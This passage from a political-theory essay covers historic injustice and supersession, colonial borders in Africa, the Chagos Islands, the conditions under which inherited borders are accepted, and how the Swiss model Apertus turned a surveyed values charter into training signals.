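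Waldron takes seriously the worry that his argument rewards anyone who can hold on to stolen land long enough. He answers that people should stop an injustice while it is happening, and that the chance that it will later be superseded gives them no reason to wait. He thinks that once circumstances have changed, denying people their due to deter future conquerors would be like hanging an innocent man to frighten criminals. He accepts that his view may validate the results of successful ethnic cleansing if the victims have no real prospect of returning.

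His answer protects the settlers' children better than it protects the state that sent their parents. A child has a claim to water, a home and a vote somewhere, but not to have a particular government rule her village. Other countries can therefore refuse to recognise an annexation, or insist on self-government for the annexed population, without driving anyone out or wronging the children.

The example also concerns water rather than votes. Suppose 70 members of group F and 30 members of group G now live at the waterhole. The drought gives everyone a right to drink, but this does not mean the 70 members of F may set the ration by majority vote. Waldron thinks people brought together by events should share resources as though they were a new community, which suggests equal votes. But a new community could also require both groups to agree to any change in the ration.

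Other scholars accept that supersession is possible but doubt that it has happened. Patton, in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, thinks it unclear whether the colonisation of Australia meets the conditions. According to Turtle Talk's summary, *Douglas Sanderson’s “Against Supercession”* (2011), the legal scholar Douglas Sanderson replies that Waldron overlooks wrongs that governments are still committing against Indigenous people. These wrongs are like continuing to take more than a fair share of the water, which a drought does not excuse even though it can excuse sharing.

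In *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, Harrison (2021) separates a claim to get something back from a claim to have a wrong repaired, and argues that changed circumstances can cancel only the first. Suppose group G lost half its cattle in the years before the drought because group F drank the water. Group F may now stay at the waterhole, but it still owes group G for the cattle.

The philosopher A. John Simmons gives a different reply in *Historical Rights and Fair Shares* (1995). He accepts that scarcity may reduce what the original owners can claim, but argues that they can still claim a fair share of the particular thing they lost. On this view, a Māori tribe could still claim some of its old land, and an equal share of the country's wealth would not be a full substitute.

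### Consent, occupancy and equal terms

Simmons argues in *Boundaries of Authority* (2016) that good government cannot make up for a conquest. Many theorists justify a state's hold on its territory by the order and rights it provides there. He objects that a well-run state could then annex a well-run neighbour and have as good a claim as the government it replaced. Sweden, for example, could have justified keeping Norway in 1905 by governing it well. Simmons instead follows John Locke in basing a state's authority on the consent of the people who live there, so enclosing a group within a border does not give the state authority over it if the group never consented.

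Simmons's requirement of consent captures the complaint of conquered peoples, but nearly everyone else could make the same complaint, since few people have ever consented to their state. Simmons accepts that existing states have much weaker claims than their governments think. His theory is more useful for criticising a border than for choosing an electorate, because a state with only willing members might have holes in its territory wherever a farmer had refused to join.

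In *Territorial Sovereignty* (2019), Anna Stilz starts from a right of occupancy. People build their lives around the jobs, friends and churches in a place, and she argues that they have a right to go on living there if they settled without wronging others. This explains why removing people is wrong even if they owned nothing. Most Chagossians, for example, descended from enslaved people French planters had brought to the islands, and they lived on plantations that belonged to others. The right also protects the grandchildren of settlers, who did not choose where to be born.

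A right to live somewhere doesn't by itself give anyone a right to rule the other people who live there. Stilz therefore adds that people should be able to regard their political institutions as their own. On this view, a group that persistently rejects the state has a claim to govern itself, at least on some matters.

In *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013), Lea Ypi argues that colonialism is wrong because it creates and upholds a political association that denies some of its members equal terms. Her argument does not depend on claims to land, so on her account such an association would be wrong even if the colonisers had bought every acre at a fair price.

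If Ypi's account requires only equal terms within an association, a colonial power could put things right by giving everyone an equal vote. France went some way towards this in 1958, when Muslim Algerians, including women, voted on a single roll with European settlers. But an equal vote by then gave Algerians only a small minority of the votes in an association they had never agreed to join. If equal terms must also cover the decision to form the association, Ypi's view comes close to Simmons's demand for consent, but applied to peoples rather than individuals.

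### What the borders did to Africa

Researchers can test part of the objection to where colonial borders run by comparing places that a border divides with places that it does not. In *Artificial States*, Alesina, Easterly and Matuszeski (2006) developed two measures for countries around the world. The first is the share of a country's population that belongs to groups that also live in a neighbouring country. The second is how straight the country's land borders are, on the theory that colonial officials drew straight borders on maps while local people produced crooked ones.

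To measure straightness, they laid grids of twelve different sizes over each border and counted the boxes it crossed. Halving the box size doubles the count for a perfectly straight line, which has a dimension of 1, and quadruples it for a line so crooked that it fills the page, which has a dimension of 2. Sudan's border scored 1.0245 and France's 1.0429.

Countries with more divided groups were much poorer. An increase from Vietnam's share, 3 per cent, to Latvia's, 42 per cent, was associated with income per head less than half as high. Straight borders were also associated with worse outcomes, but those results mostly disappeared once Alesina and colleagues controlled for whether a country had been a colony. The effects of straight borders are therefore hard to separate from the other effects of colonial rule. Neither measure had a clear link to wars.

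Michalopoulos and Papaioannou compared ethnic homelands rather than whole countries. They laid modern borders over a map of 825 African groups around the time of colonisation, and counted 229 as split because at least 10 per cent of their land lay in a second country. The split homelands looked much like the others, including in their record of earlier wars, except that they had more land and more lakes. But political violence between 1997 and 2013 was about 40 per cent more intense in the split homelands. The American Economic Association's *Are colonial-era borders drawn by Europeans holding Africa back?* (2016) reports that the published version of the study found 57 per cent more incidents. Armies from neighbouring states also intervened more often in split homelands, and national governments were about 7 percentage points more likely to discriminate against split groups.

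In *Endogenous Colonial Borders*, Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet (2024) dispute that Europeans drew the lines with no regard for local politics, which would make the comparison almost like an experiment. They examined treaties and diplomatic histories for all 107 borders between African colonies and found that older political frontiers had directly shaped 66 of them, or 62 per cent. Straight lines were a main feature of 37 per cent, mostly in deserts, whereas Alesina and colleagues had estimated that 80 per cent follow lines of latitude and longitude.

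Europeans cared about old frontiers because a treaty with an African ruler gave them a claim to everything he governed. Some rulers used this to their advantage. When Britain and Belgium divided German East Africa after the First World War, they cut the region of Gisaka off from Rwanda. The Rwandan king Musinga protested, with support from Belgian officials and the Catholic Church, and the two powers moved the border. Britain and France, which had divided German Togoland between them, also discussed moving the stretch of their border that split the Ewe people. They left it in place because the Ewe had no central state with a recognisable frontier.

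This weakens the comparison between split and undivided groups. If Europeans tended to divide peoples without central states, some of the later violence may come from the lack of a central state rather than from the border. Michalopoulos and Papaioannou checked for several such differences between the groups and found none that mattered. The border therefore probably did some of the harm, but the size of the effect is less certain.

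Paine and colleagues also doubt that more careful mapmakers would have done much better. Most older African states were too small to become colonies of the size Europeans created, so officials would have merged strangers into large states wherever they drew the lines. Any fixed border would also have divided peoples who moved around and lived among each other.

None of this makes the borders legitimate, since Britain could follow the frontier of a kingdom exactly and still rule the people inside it by force. But the findings do help a defender of inherited borders, because they suggest that redrawing Africa's map would not remove most of the harm that colonial rule did.

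### Who speaks for the Chagos Islands

Britain governed the Chagos Islands from Mauritius until 1965, when it split them off, three years before Mauritius became independent. It evicted as many as 2,000 people from the islands in the 1960s and 1970s, according to ABC News' *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos* (2026). In 1970 a Foreign Office legal adviser recommended "maintaining the fiction" that the islands had no permanent population, because Britain would have had duties under the United Nations Charter towards a settled people.

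The expulsion from the Chagos Islands also determined who could be consulted there later. In 2013 Britain held a referendum in the Falkland Islands, where all but three voters chose to remain British, and it has relied on the result against Argentina's claim ever since. A referendum of current residents in the Chagos Islands would poll about 2,500 personnel on the base, most of them American.

In February 2019 the International Court of Justice advised, by thirteen votes to one, that Britain had to end its administration of the Chagos Islands as rapidly as possible. Mauritian leaders had agreed to the islands' separation in 1965, but Mauritius was still a colony, and the court found that the agreement did not reflect the free will of the people concerned. If the court had accepted the borders as they stood on independence day, Britain would have kept the islands, because it had detached them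 before then. The court instead treated the whole colony as one unit, so the people concerned were the people of Mauritius, which lies some 2,000 kilometres from the islands and has well over a million inhabitants. The court left the resettlement of the Chagossians to the UN General Assembly.

In May 2025 Britain and Mauritius signed a treaty that would give Mauritius sovereignty over the Chagos Islands and let Britain lease back Diego Garcia, the largest of them, for at least 99 years. The Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026) describes this as replacing a colonial arrangement with one founded on Mauritian consent. Chagossians had no vote on the treaty and were divided over it. Olivier Bancoult, who leads a large group of them in Mauritius, supported it, while two Chagossian women in Britain went to court on the day of the signing to try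 to stop it. The treaty would let Mauritius resettle people on the other islands but not on Diego Garcia, where many Chagossian families came from.

The treaty is not in force. US President Donald Trump turned against it in January 2026, and the British bill to implement it ran out of time in May. In September the defence secretary, Wes Streeting, said Britain could not go ahead without American support. In UK Parliament's *Chagos Islands* (2026), the government calls control of Diego Garcia "the entire basis" of the agreement, which leaves little room for the islanders' wishes.

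A bill in the House of Lords would require a referendum of Chagossians before any transfer. The government rejected a referendum in October, and allAfrica's *Chagos* (2026) reports that the bill's next stage has been delayed until 2027. A referendum would at least give a say to the people whom Britain removed, but someone would first have to decide whether grandchildren born in Port Louis or Crawley could vote. Britain could have avoided that difficulty by asking the islanders in 1965, while they still lived there.

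### Redrawing, autonomy and compensation

A new border can help a people who live together in one place, as independence did in Algeria. But even a justified change can itself displace people. About a million people, most of them European settlers, left Algeria in 1962, many in fear. A new border also does not, on its own, bring back people a state has expelled.

Autonomy keeps the border but takes some decisions away from the majority. In 1953 Denmark changed Greenland from a colony into an ordinary part of the kingdom without holding a vote there. In 1972 about 70 per cent of Greenland's voters opposed joining the European Economic Community, but the kingdom as a whole voted to join, so Greenland had to join too. Greenland gained home rule in 1979, voted to leave the Community in 1982 and left in 1985, while Denmark stayed. In Miller's terms, home rule changed the scope of what the Danish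 majority could decide. Greenland still has only two of the 179 seats in the Danish parliament, so autonomy protects it only on matters that the law transfers to Greenland.

Compensation can reach people wherever they live and does not require anyone to move. But it is often small compared with the loss. Waldron reports that the Crown acquired 34 million acres from the Māori tribe Ngāi Tahu for just over £14,750, or about a tenth of a penny an acre. In 1998 the tribe received an apology and a settlement worth NZ$170 million, a small part of what the land was worth by then.

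Money also does not replace membership. In 1982 Britain paid £4 million to Chagossians in Mauritius, about £3,000 for each of the 1,344 recipients, and asked them to give up their claim to return. A payment can cover a lost house, but it can't give the islanders a say in what happens to the islands. The loss of that say matters most to an objection about who belongs to the demos.

### Te Hiku Media and the Māori language

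A people who live among the majority can claim autonomy over a particular matter rather than a territory, and one Māori organisation has done so for AI training data. In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster that belongs to five tribes in the far north of New Zealand, asked people to record themselves reading Māori sentences. About 2,500 people gave it more than 300 hours of speech in ten days, and its engineers used the recordings to build software that turns spoken Māori into text.

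Lionbridge, an American company, then offered to pay for Māori recordings, and Te Hiku refused. New Zealand's schools had once punished children for speaking Māori, and Te Hiku's leaders objected that outsiders could sell the language back to the people who had nearly lost it. They released their work under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Te Hiku looks after the data without claiming to own it, and anyone using it needs permission and must show that the use would benefit Māori. When OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition system whose training data included over a thousand hours of Māori audio, Te Hiku's engineers objected that nobody had asked Māori.

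Te Hiku does not dispute that Māori are New Zealand citizens, and it has received millions of dollars in government research funding. But it does not accept that a government representing all New Zealanders may decide for Māori what happens to their language. If parliament offered a national AI project every Māori recording in the public archives, most of the voters who elected that parliament would not be Māori.

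The claim is strongest for the recordings that speakers gave to Te Hiku on known terms. It is harder to extend to the whole language, because other tribes may want different terms, and a Māori teacher in Auckland may just want her phone to recognize her speech. Someone would have to decide which Māori can give permission on behalf of the others, and the five tribes that own Te Hiku cannot settle that by voting among themselves.

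## Conditions that made arbitrary boundaries tolerable

Frederick Whelan thought that democracy works only where people find their inherited boundary acceptable. Hardly anyone in Lille now wants to leave France, although Louis XIV took the city by siege in 1667, whereas France's conquest of Algeria ended in a war of independence. Six conditions, drawn from different writers, help to explain when people find a boundary acceptable, and a border can meet some of them but not others.

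### Belonging to the same people

The political scientist Dankwart Rustow asked in *Transitions to Democracy* (1970) what brings a democracy into existence. Other scholars had pointed to wealth, schooling or shared democratic beliefs. Rustow required only one background condition, national unity, meaning that the great majority of citizens have no doubt about which political community they belong to. He quoted Jennings's remark about deciding who the people are. He thought unity was firmest where people took it for granted.

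People united in this sense can still disagree bitterly. Rustow thought that a new democracy grows out of "a hot family feud", a long struggle between groups such as social classes that ends when both sides accept democratic rules. Voters who lose an election to people they regard as foreigners see the result as foreign rule, whereas those who regard the winners as compatriots can bear losing because they can try again in a few years.

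In *Sweden's Transition to Democracy* (1971), Rustow described how Sweden went from having one of the most restrictive franchises of any constitutional state in 1900 to giving all adults the vote by 1921. Conservatives and reformers fought over the franchise for decades, but nobody disputed who the Swedes were. The frontiers had not moved since 1658, and a land tax and a conscription system had long tied the whole population to one administration. In his account, Swedes agreed on democracy only after they had begun to practise it.

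Rustow had to set aside Sweden's union with Norway to call Sweden's frontiers settled, and he did so because Norway had its own administration. Baogang He (2001), in *The National Identity Problem and Democratization*, mentions a similar reading of the Soviet collapse, in which the break-up confirms Rustow's theory because it settled the question of identity and left the new countries free to democratise. But no evidence could count against Rustow's condition of national unity if a country that holds together counts as united and one that splits counts as several united countries.

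Researchers therefore have to measure unity before a crisis, by asking people which state they want to live in or by counting votes for parties that reject the border. By that standard, unity was weak in Canada in 1995, when 49.4 per cent of Quebec's voters supported sovereignty, yet Canada remained a stable democracy. In Bosnia's referendum in early 1992, nearly everyone who voted chose independence, but most Bosnian Serbs boycotted it, and war began within weeks. A democracy can survive doubts about belonging, but people who have them will ask for a justification of the border, and the inherited-boundaries view cannot provide it.

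### A protector for everyone

A border also determines which government looks after whom. In *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988), the philosopher Robert Goodin argued that duties to compatriots are general duties to all human beings, which states divide among themselves because the work goes better that way. He compared this to a crowded beach. Everyone has a duty to save a drowning swimmer, but if hundreds of people plunge in at once, they get in each other's way and more people may drown. If the beach has a lifeguard, the duty is hers because someone appointed her, whatever their reasons.

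Goodin's account gives arbitrary boundaries unusually good support. He accepts that people mostly end up with their state through "historical accidents and conventions", but argues that this hardly matters. He compares states to doctors in a hospital, where a patient is better off with any one doctor in charge of her case than with all of them at once. The arrangement works as long as every patient is assigned a doctor and every doctor is competent.

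The model also fits cases where a state must treat foreigners better than its own citizens. Under customary international law, as Goodin reads it, a government may build a dam that disadvantages its own people downstream, but not one that disadvantages people in another country. When he wrote, American law capped a nuclear operator's liability at $560 million, but the cap would not have limited what Canadians could recover if a reactor in Detroit had contaminated Canada. A state may ask its citizens for occasional sacrifices in schemes that benefit them all, but it has no such authority over people in another state's care. A nuclear test near the Mexican border would therefore be worse than the same test in Nevada. Arrhenius drew the opposite conclusion from the inherited-boundaries view.

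### When the protector is missing or too weak

UNHCR reported 4.4 million stateless people at the end of 2024, but the true number is higher because the data covered only about a hundred countries. Many more people are citizens of a state that does not protect them. The agency estimated that war, persecution and serious disorder had displaced 123.2 million people, about one in 67 people worldwide, and that 73.5 million of them were still inside their own country.

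Goodin holds that when a person has no working protector, the duty to protect them returns to all states together. The person becomes their "residual responsibility," like a patient left off every doctor's list by a clerical error.

Adding a second beach to the example shows how much this can demand. Suppose each beach has a lifeguard who can save ten swimmers, and five people are drowning off the north beach and twenty off the south. If each lifeguard looks after only her own beach, they save fifteen people and ten drown. If the northern lifeguard goes south after her fifth rescue, they save twenty and five drown. But if ten people had been drowning in the north, leaving would not have saved anyone extra, so she should have stayed. A state may therefore put its citizens first while their needs are as urgent as those of outsiders. Once their needs are less urgent, a state that still puts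 them first is like a lifeguard who gives swimming lessons while people drown on the next beach. Goodin concluded that in the existing world it is often, and perhaps ordinarily, wrong to give compatriots priority.

This duty is hard to enforce because it falls on states as a group, and each can wait for another to act. Goodin says that no particular state has to take in a given refugee, but that it is wrong for any state to press its own citizens' claims hard against people who have no advocate. Most refugees go to a neighbouring country, and low- and middle-income countries hosted 73 per cent of all refugees at the end of 2024. Since Goodin thinks each state needs resources that match the number of people in its care, richer states would have to give these hosts money or take in some of their refugees.

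His argument is about protection, but it also bears on who may vote. He presumes that states may deny resident foreigners political rights because these people can take part in politics in their home country. A stateless woman born in Narva has no other country, so this reason does not apply to her. Estonia can reply that she may apply for citizenship, but that justifies excluding her only if she has a fair chance of getting it.

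But protection cannot be the only justification for a border, because even on Goodin's account people want more than competent protection from a state. Critics told him that, on his model, a poor state might have to volunteer to become a richer one's colony. He answered that this would follow only if the poor state's citizens had no very strong interest in national autonomy and the colonial power truly looked after them.

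### Effects that stay inside

If every effect of a state's decisions fell on people who lived under its laws and voted in its elections, the all-affected principle, the all-subjected principle and the inherited list of citizens would include the same people. Nobody would then have to choose between them.

The British political theorist David Held argued in the 1990s that democratic theory had long assumed this match between the people who decide and the people who live with the results. He thought the match had broken down, and gave interest rates as one example. In 1981 the American central bank let its main rate rise to nearly 20 per cent to stop inflation at home. Interest on Mexico's dollar debts rose too, and in August 1982, after oil prices had also fallen, Mexico announced that it could not pay. The American political theorist Benjamin Barber, in *Strong Democracy*, likewise describes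 globalisation as eroding the national sovereignty that traditional democracies depended on.

Researchers can measure some of these effects. Since the late 1970s a European monitoring programme has estimated how much of each country's air pollution comes from every other country. In the 1980s roughly nine-tenths of the sulphur that fell on Norway came from abroad, and acid water killed the fish in thousands of Norwegian lakes. Electing a different government in Norway would not have changed much of this. Europe has since cut its sulphur emissions by more than 80 per cent, partly through treaties, so the group that decides can match the group affected more closely without any change in who votes.

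In a 2005 essay, the American philosopher Nancy Fraser argued that from the end of the Second World War until about the 1970s, people took the territorial state for granted in most disputes about justice. They argued over what citizens owed each other and rarely asked whether fellow citizens were the right group to consider.

A border can seem acceptable because the people it leaves out do not know who is harming them. Spray cans released ozone-damaging gases for decades before two chemists worked out the danger in 1974. Until then, people in Iceland could not have known to object to hair spray used in Waco, Texas. Polls and protests do not reveal harm of this kind, so they cannot replace measurements of the effects.

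### Many states and no master

The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel wrote in 1758 that a balance of power exists when no state can dominate and lay down the law to the others. Without such a balance, people can vote in their own country and still not govern themselves. In 1968 the Communist leaders of Czechoslovakia relaxed censorship and began to liberalise, but in August Soviet-led troops invaded and ended the reforms. Changing who could vote in Czechoslovakia would not have helped, because the decision lay with Moscow.

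Shares of world output or military spending roughly indicate this danger, but a better sign is whether weak states can refuse a strong one without suffering much for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession* observes that smaller states become feasible as the fear of forcible annexation fades and trade barriers fall.

Rainer Bauböck counts the existence of many bounded states among the "circumstances of democracy", the conditions under which democracy is both necessary and possible. Pellegrino (2018), in *The circumstances and context of bounded democracy. Some qualms*, reconstructs his argument:

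1. Democracy is necessary where people disagree deeply, because it makes decisions legitimate even for those who opposed them.
2. Territorial borders keep such people together. If religion, ideology or descent defined membership instead, each community would consist largely of the like-minded.
3. So democracy needs territorial borders.

If this is right, an arbitrary line can be an advantage, because a border that follows a river or an old county boundary is more likely to include people of several creeds than one drawn around a single creed. But this argument, like Song's case for the state, supports having borders without supporting keeping them where they are.

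Pellegrino doubts each step of Bauböck's argument that democracy is pointless where people agree. Greek city-states practised a form of democracy though they were much less diverse than modern countries. Pellegrino also imagines a scientist whose device makes someone want an ice cream, whether or not that person would have wanted one anyway. The person may get what they would have chosen, but they are not free. In the same way, an autocrat who gave a like-minded people the laws they wanted would still treat them as children. Bauböck makes the same complaint about benevolent autocrats elsewhere in his book, so he can hardly maintain that democracy is pointless where people agree.

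Pellegrino also finds no good reason why a single world electorate could not govern itself. Even if he is right, that would not make one dominant state acceptable, because only its own citizens would have a vote on the power that ruled everybody.

### A way out

Bauböck argues that people's voice counts for more when they can leave, because rulers then have a reason to listen. He adds that leaving should not be too easy, or people will go instead of trying to improve things. Pellegrino replies that people with no way out have the strongest incentive to challenge an oppressive government, and that if leaving were easy everywhere, such governments would soon lose most of their population.

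East Germany's history supports Bauböck's view of the value of exit. More than two and a half million people had left by the time the government closed the border in Berlin in 1961. East Germans had strong reasons to protest for most of the next 28 years, but few protested openly. Mass protest came in the autumn of 1989, just after Hungary had opened its border with Austria and thousands were leaving again. The one earlier mass uprising, in 1953, also took place while people could still get out through Berlin. People who cannot leave have less to threaten their rulers with, though they may have more to complain about. The chance to leave may not fully explain the 1989 protests, because by then the Soviet Union was also no longer willing to send tanks.

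The United Nations counted 304 million international migrants in 2024, or 3.7 per cent of the world's population. This fits another of Bauböck's assumptions, that people mostly stay in one country, but it does not measure how many could leave if they wished. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country but no general right to enter another. A better measure would be the number of countries that would let a given person settle, which may be zero for an unskilled worker from a poor country. Even an easy exit does little for a community that wants to govern itself where it already lives.

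### Decisions that can be undone

Alexis de Tocqueville wrote in 1835 that the Americans' great privilege was to be able to make mistakes they could repair. This matters for boundaries because a decision by the wrong electorate does less harm if people can reverse it later. Greenland, for example, joined the European Economic Community against its voters' wishes and left twelve years later. Suppose that a decision does one unit of harm a year to the people it leaves out, and that each year there is a chance *r* of reversing it. The expected total harm is then 1/*r*, which is 4 units if the chance is one in four and 100 units if it is one in a hundred.

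The 167 inhabitants of Bikini Atoll in the Pacific had no such remedy. The United States moved them away in 1946 and carried out 23 nuclear tests there by 1958. Some families returned in the 1970s, but the American authorities removed them again in 1978 because of the radiation, and Bikini still has no permanent community. The United States could stop the tests, but that did not make the island safe to live on. A measure of reversibility must therefore include how much damage remains after a policy ends, as well as how long the policy takes to change.

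### Whether the conditions ever held

A sceptic can reply that these conditions never fully held. In 1914 a few empires ruled much of the world, many people had no state that protected them, and epidemics had always crossed borders. If people managed without the conditions then, their absence today gives no reason to rely on borders less.

The sceptic is right about the history, but many people did not find arbitrary boundaries tolerable. Algerians fought a war to leave France, and Chagossians are still trying to go home.

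The argument assumes only that a border is easier to accept the better these conditions hold, so any decline in them weakens the case for relying on it. The conditions need not all have held at the same time. In 1980 Norway's border was a good guide to who should decide about Norwegian schools, but a poor one for the sulphur in Norwegian lakes. Some effects of a state's decisions have always crossed its border, but if a new technology carries them much further abroad, as advanced AI may, the border becomes a poor guide on more questions.

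Because the conditions have no common unit, nobody can add them up into a score for each country. Comparing the same border at two dates, or two decisions inside the same border, is more useful. The questions to ask are:

- **Belonging:** Do nearly all the people inside the border accept that they form one political community?
- **Protection:** Does everyone, inside and outside, have a state that is able and willing to protect them?
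- **Containment:** Do most of the effects fall on people who have a say in the decision?
- **Independence:** Can weaker states refuse what stronger ones demand?
- **Exit:** Can people who object leave, and will another country admit them?
- **Reversibility:** Can people undo the decision before the harm becomes permanent?

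## How national AI projects turn a population's values into training

A government can get a list of its citizens from the population register, but the list doesn't record their values. To train a model on those values, developers have to decide whom to ask, what to ask them, and how to turn the replies into numbers that a training program can use. Each decision can widen or narrow the group whose values count.

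### What "sovereign AI" means

Governments and companies often call national AI projects "sovereign AI". In *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) found no accepted definition of a sovereign LLM (a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots), so they read policy reports, interviews and industry memos to see how people use the term. Under their working definition, a sovereign LLM is developed mainly by domestic institutions, usually with public money or in line with a national plan. The developers choose training data to reflect the country's languages, culture and values, and present the model as a national alternative to the dominant, mostly English-centred ones.

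A country can want control over its AI without wanting a model with national values. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS, 2026) describes its long-term goal as sovereign infrastructure that offers an open alternative to commercial models. The canton of Ticino, for example, uses the Swiss model Apertus to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider, which would be just as useful if the model's values were not Swiss.

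In his slides, Schlag (2026), one of the leaders of Apertus, lists "Align to Swiss values" among the project's aims. Jensen Huang, whose company NVIDIA sells the chips national AI projects need, has said that sovereign AI "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history". According to *GYROval* (2026), governments increasingly see a strategic risk in relying on models that follow foreign norms.

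If a country has no national AI project, the models its people use still have values. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the American company Anthropic based its 2023 constitution for the chatbot Claude partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and partly on Apple's terms of service. Danes who used Claude had no say in how Anthropic chose between these sources.

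### Eleven articles for a Swiss model

Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built the language model Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. In the first and longest stage, the model learned to predict text in 1,811 languages, most of it from the web. The team left out pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, but it did not specifically select Swiss writers.

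The team brought in Swiss values later, and only for some questions. It used an AI model to sort prompts by how much a good answer depends on the respondent's ideology. "What is the capital of France?" scores 0, while a question about whether parents may take their children out of certain lessons scores 3. Annotators at the two universities labelled examples to test the sorting, and the best model was 73 per cent accurate. For ordinary questions, the team scored answers for quality with a program that other developers had built on Meta's Llama and trained on 26 million comparisons between answers.

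For controversial questions, the team wrote the Swiss AI Charter, an AI constitution of 11 articles based on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, federalism, consensus-building and multilingualism. The articles cover subjects such as clear answers, preventing harm, collective decisions and respect for personal choice. Article 10 requires that humans keep ultimate control and that the AI never seek power or its own preservation.

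To test public support, the team then recruited 163 Swiss residents through a laboratory at ETH and through Prolific, an online platform that pays study participants. Each respondent read all 11 articles and said how far chatbots should follow each one, from "always/definitely yes" to "always/definitely not". Hernández-Cano and colleagues report average agreement of 97.3 per cent, but this excludes "neutral/unsure" answers. With those included, 90.8 per cent agreed, 3.0 per cent disagreed and 5.7 per cent were neutral or unsure, with the remainder due to rounding.

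The reported sample size of 163 doesn't fit the results. The team used answers only from the 88 per cent or so of respondents who passed an attention check, which would leave about 143 people. One person would then be 0.7 per cent of the total, or 0.6 per cent if all 163 were counted, yet several entries in the published table are 0.5 per cent. An entry that small requires at least 182 answers, and most rows fit a total of about 185. If 185 people were the 88 per cent who passed, the team must have recruited about 210. The discrepancy hardly affects the level of agreement, but it leaves unclear how many people approved the charter.

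The team surveyed residents of Switzerland, which came closer to the all-subjected principle than using the state's own list of voters would have. Foreign nationals make up over a quarter of the country's population and cannot vote in federal referendums, while Swiss citizens abroad can. The published table does not separate citizens from foreigners or one language group from another. A proportional sample of 185 would include about 15 people whose main language is Italian and one whose main language is Romansh, too few to show whether either group objected.

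The respondents also approved a charter they had not written. They could reject an article but not amend it or add a twelfth, and they gave a single answer to each article, which contained three to nine clauses. Hernández-Cano and colleagues conclude that the charter "captures shared Swiss values". The survey is evidence that the respondents share these values, but little evidence that the values are distinctively Swiss, because people almost everywhere want clear, accurate and harmless answers. A parallel survey in Norway or Japan would have shown whether the Swiss differ.

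Respondents ranked verified facts and sound reasoning well ahead of the other articles in importance. They ranked collective decision-making, the article closest to Switzerland's tradition of direct democracy, among the least important. The article on resolving conflicts between values also ranked low, although the team used the charter specifically for questions on which values conflict.

People who agree on every article may still disagree about a case. Swiss law allows people without a selfish motive to help someone commit suicide. Suppose a terminally ill woman in Bern asks a chatbot how the law works and which organisations she could speak to. One reader of the charter might want the chatbot to answer because Article 8 protects her autonomy, while another might want it to refuse because Article 4 requires it to prevent harm. In the survey, 90.7 per cent of respondents supported Article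 8 and 97.8 per cent supported Article 4, so most must have supported both.

### From the charter to a training signal

To apply the charter, the team first collected many answers to each controversial question. Some came from other AI models, which the team told to answer as invented people or as a persona based on the charter, and ten came from Apertus. Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, then read the charter, the question and one answer at a time, and rated the answer from 1 to 9 without giving reasons.

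The team scored each answer by averaging Qwen's possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. If Qwen gave a 50 per cent probability to 7, 30 per cent to 8 and 20 per cent to 6, for example, the answer scored 7.1. Qwen then compared the five best answers in pairs to rank them.

To check the ratings, the researchers had Qwen make a good answer progressively worse, for instance by adding false facts or typing errors, and tested whether it ranked the versions correctly. This shows that Qwen can recognise a bad answer, but not that it would balance Articles 4 and 8 as Swiss residents would. The team could have tested that by asking residents to rate some of the same answers.

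The last step uses a method called Quantile Reward Policy Optimization. It raises the probability of answers that rank high and lowers the probability of answers that rank low, by making the following quantity as small as possible:

Loss = average of [R − β log Z − β log(π / π₀)]²

Here R is the share of Apertus's own ten answers that score no higher than the answer in question, so it is 1 for an answer that none of them beats. π is the probability that the model now gives to that answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage. β sets how strongly the method resists change, and Z = β(e^(1/β) − 1) keeps the probabilities on the right scale. The loss is zero when

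π / π₀ = e^(R/β) / Z

With β = 1, the target probability for a top-ranked answer is 1.58 times its old probability, and the target for the lowest-ranked of the ten is 0.64 times. The team divided β by the length of the answer, which reduced it to about 0.03 on average. At that value, the target is 33 times the old probability for the top answer, 1.2 times for one with R = 0.9 and 0.04 times for one with R = 0.8. Training may not reach these targets, but they show how strongly the method favours the very best answers.

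Since R depends only on rank, the best of ten poor answers gets the same reward as the best of ten good ones. The formula also doesn't use the residents' survey answers. If only 60 per cent had supported an article, Qwen would have applied it the same way unless the team had rewritten it. The population therefore affected the training only through the team's decision to keep the text it had written.

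### Changes in Apertus 1.5

Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) announced a new version of Apertus in July 2026 and the renaming of the Swiss AI Charter to the Apertus Charter. The new name suits a model with users well beyond Switzerland. Public AI distributes it internationally, and Ibrahim's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026) reports more than four million downloads. In Miller's terms, the model's domain is much wider than the constituency that approved its charter.

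Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, explain that the team also replaced the scoring method:

1. Apertus answers a question.
2. A newer Qwen model reads the answer and the charter, and writes advice on how to follow the charter more closely.
3. The team adds this advice to the question and measures how likely Apertus now finds each word of its original answer.
4. Training moves Apertus towards those probabilities when it sees the question without the advice.

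The questions came from a set of 8,354 English safety prompts. The team also tried PRISM, a collection of conversations with people from many countries, but the safety prompts improved adherence to the charter more.

Other goals limited how far the developers followed the charter. When Apertus criticised its own answers instead of relying on Qwen, it followed the charter better, winning 73 per cent of comparisons rather than 67. But its mathematics scores fell by roughly 3 per cent, so the team kept Qwen. The team left the charter stage out of the larger, 70-billion-parameter model because that model's mathematics had become worse. After the release, the researchers traced the decline to a mismatch in settings between two training runs.

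The smaller model's results also suggest that much of the charter describes good conduct in general. The model's charter score rose by 22.5 points in an earlier stage, when a Qwen model judged answers only on helpfulness and did not see the charter. The charter stage added another 9.9 points.

### Letting the public write the principles

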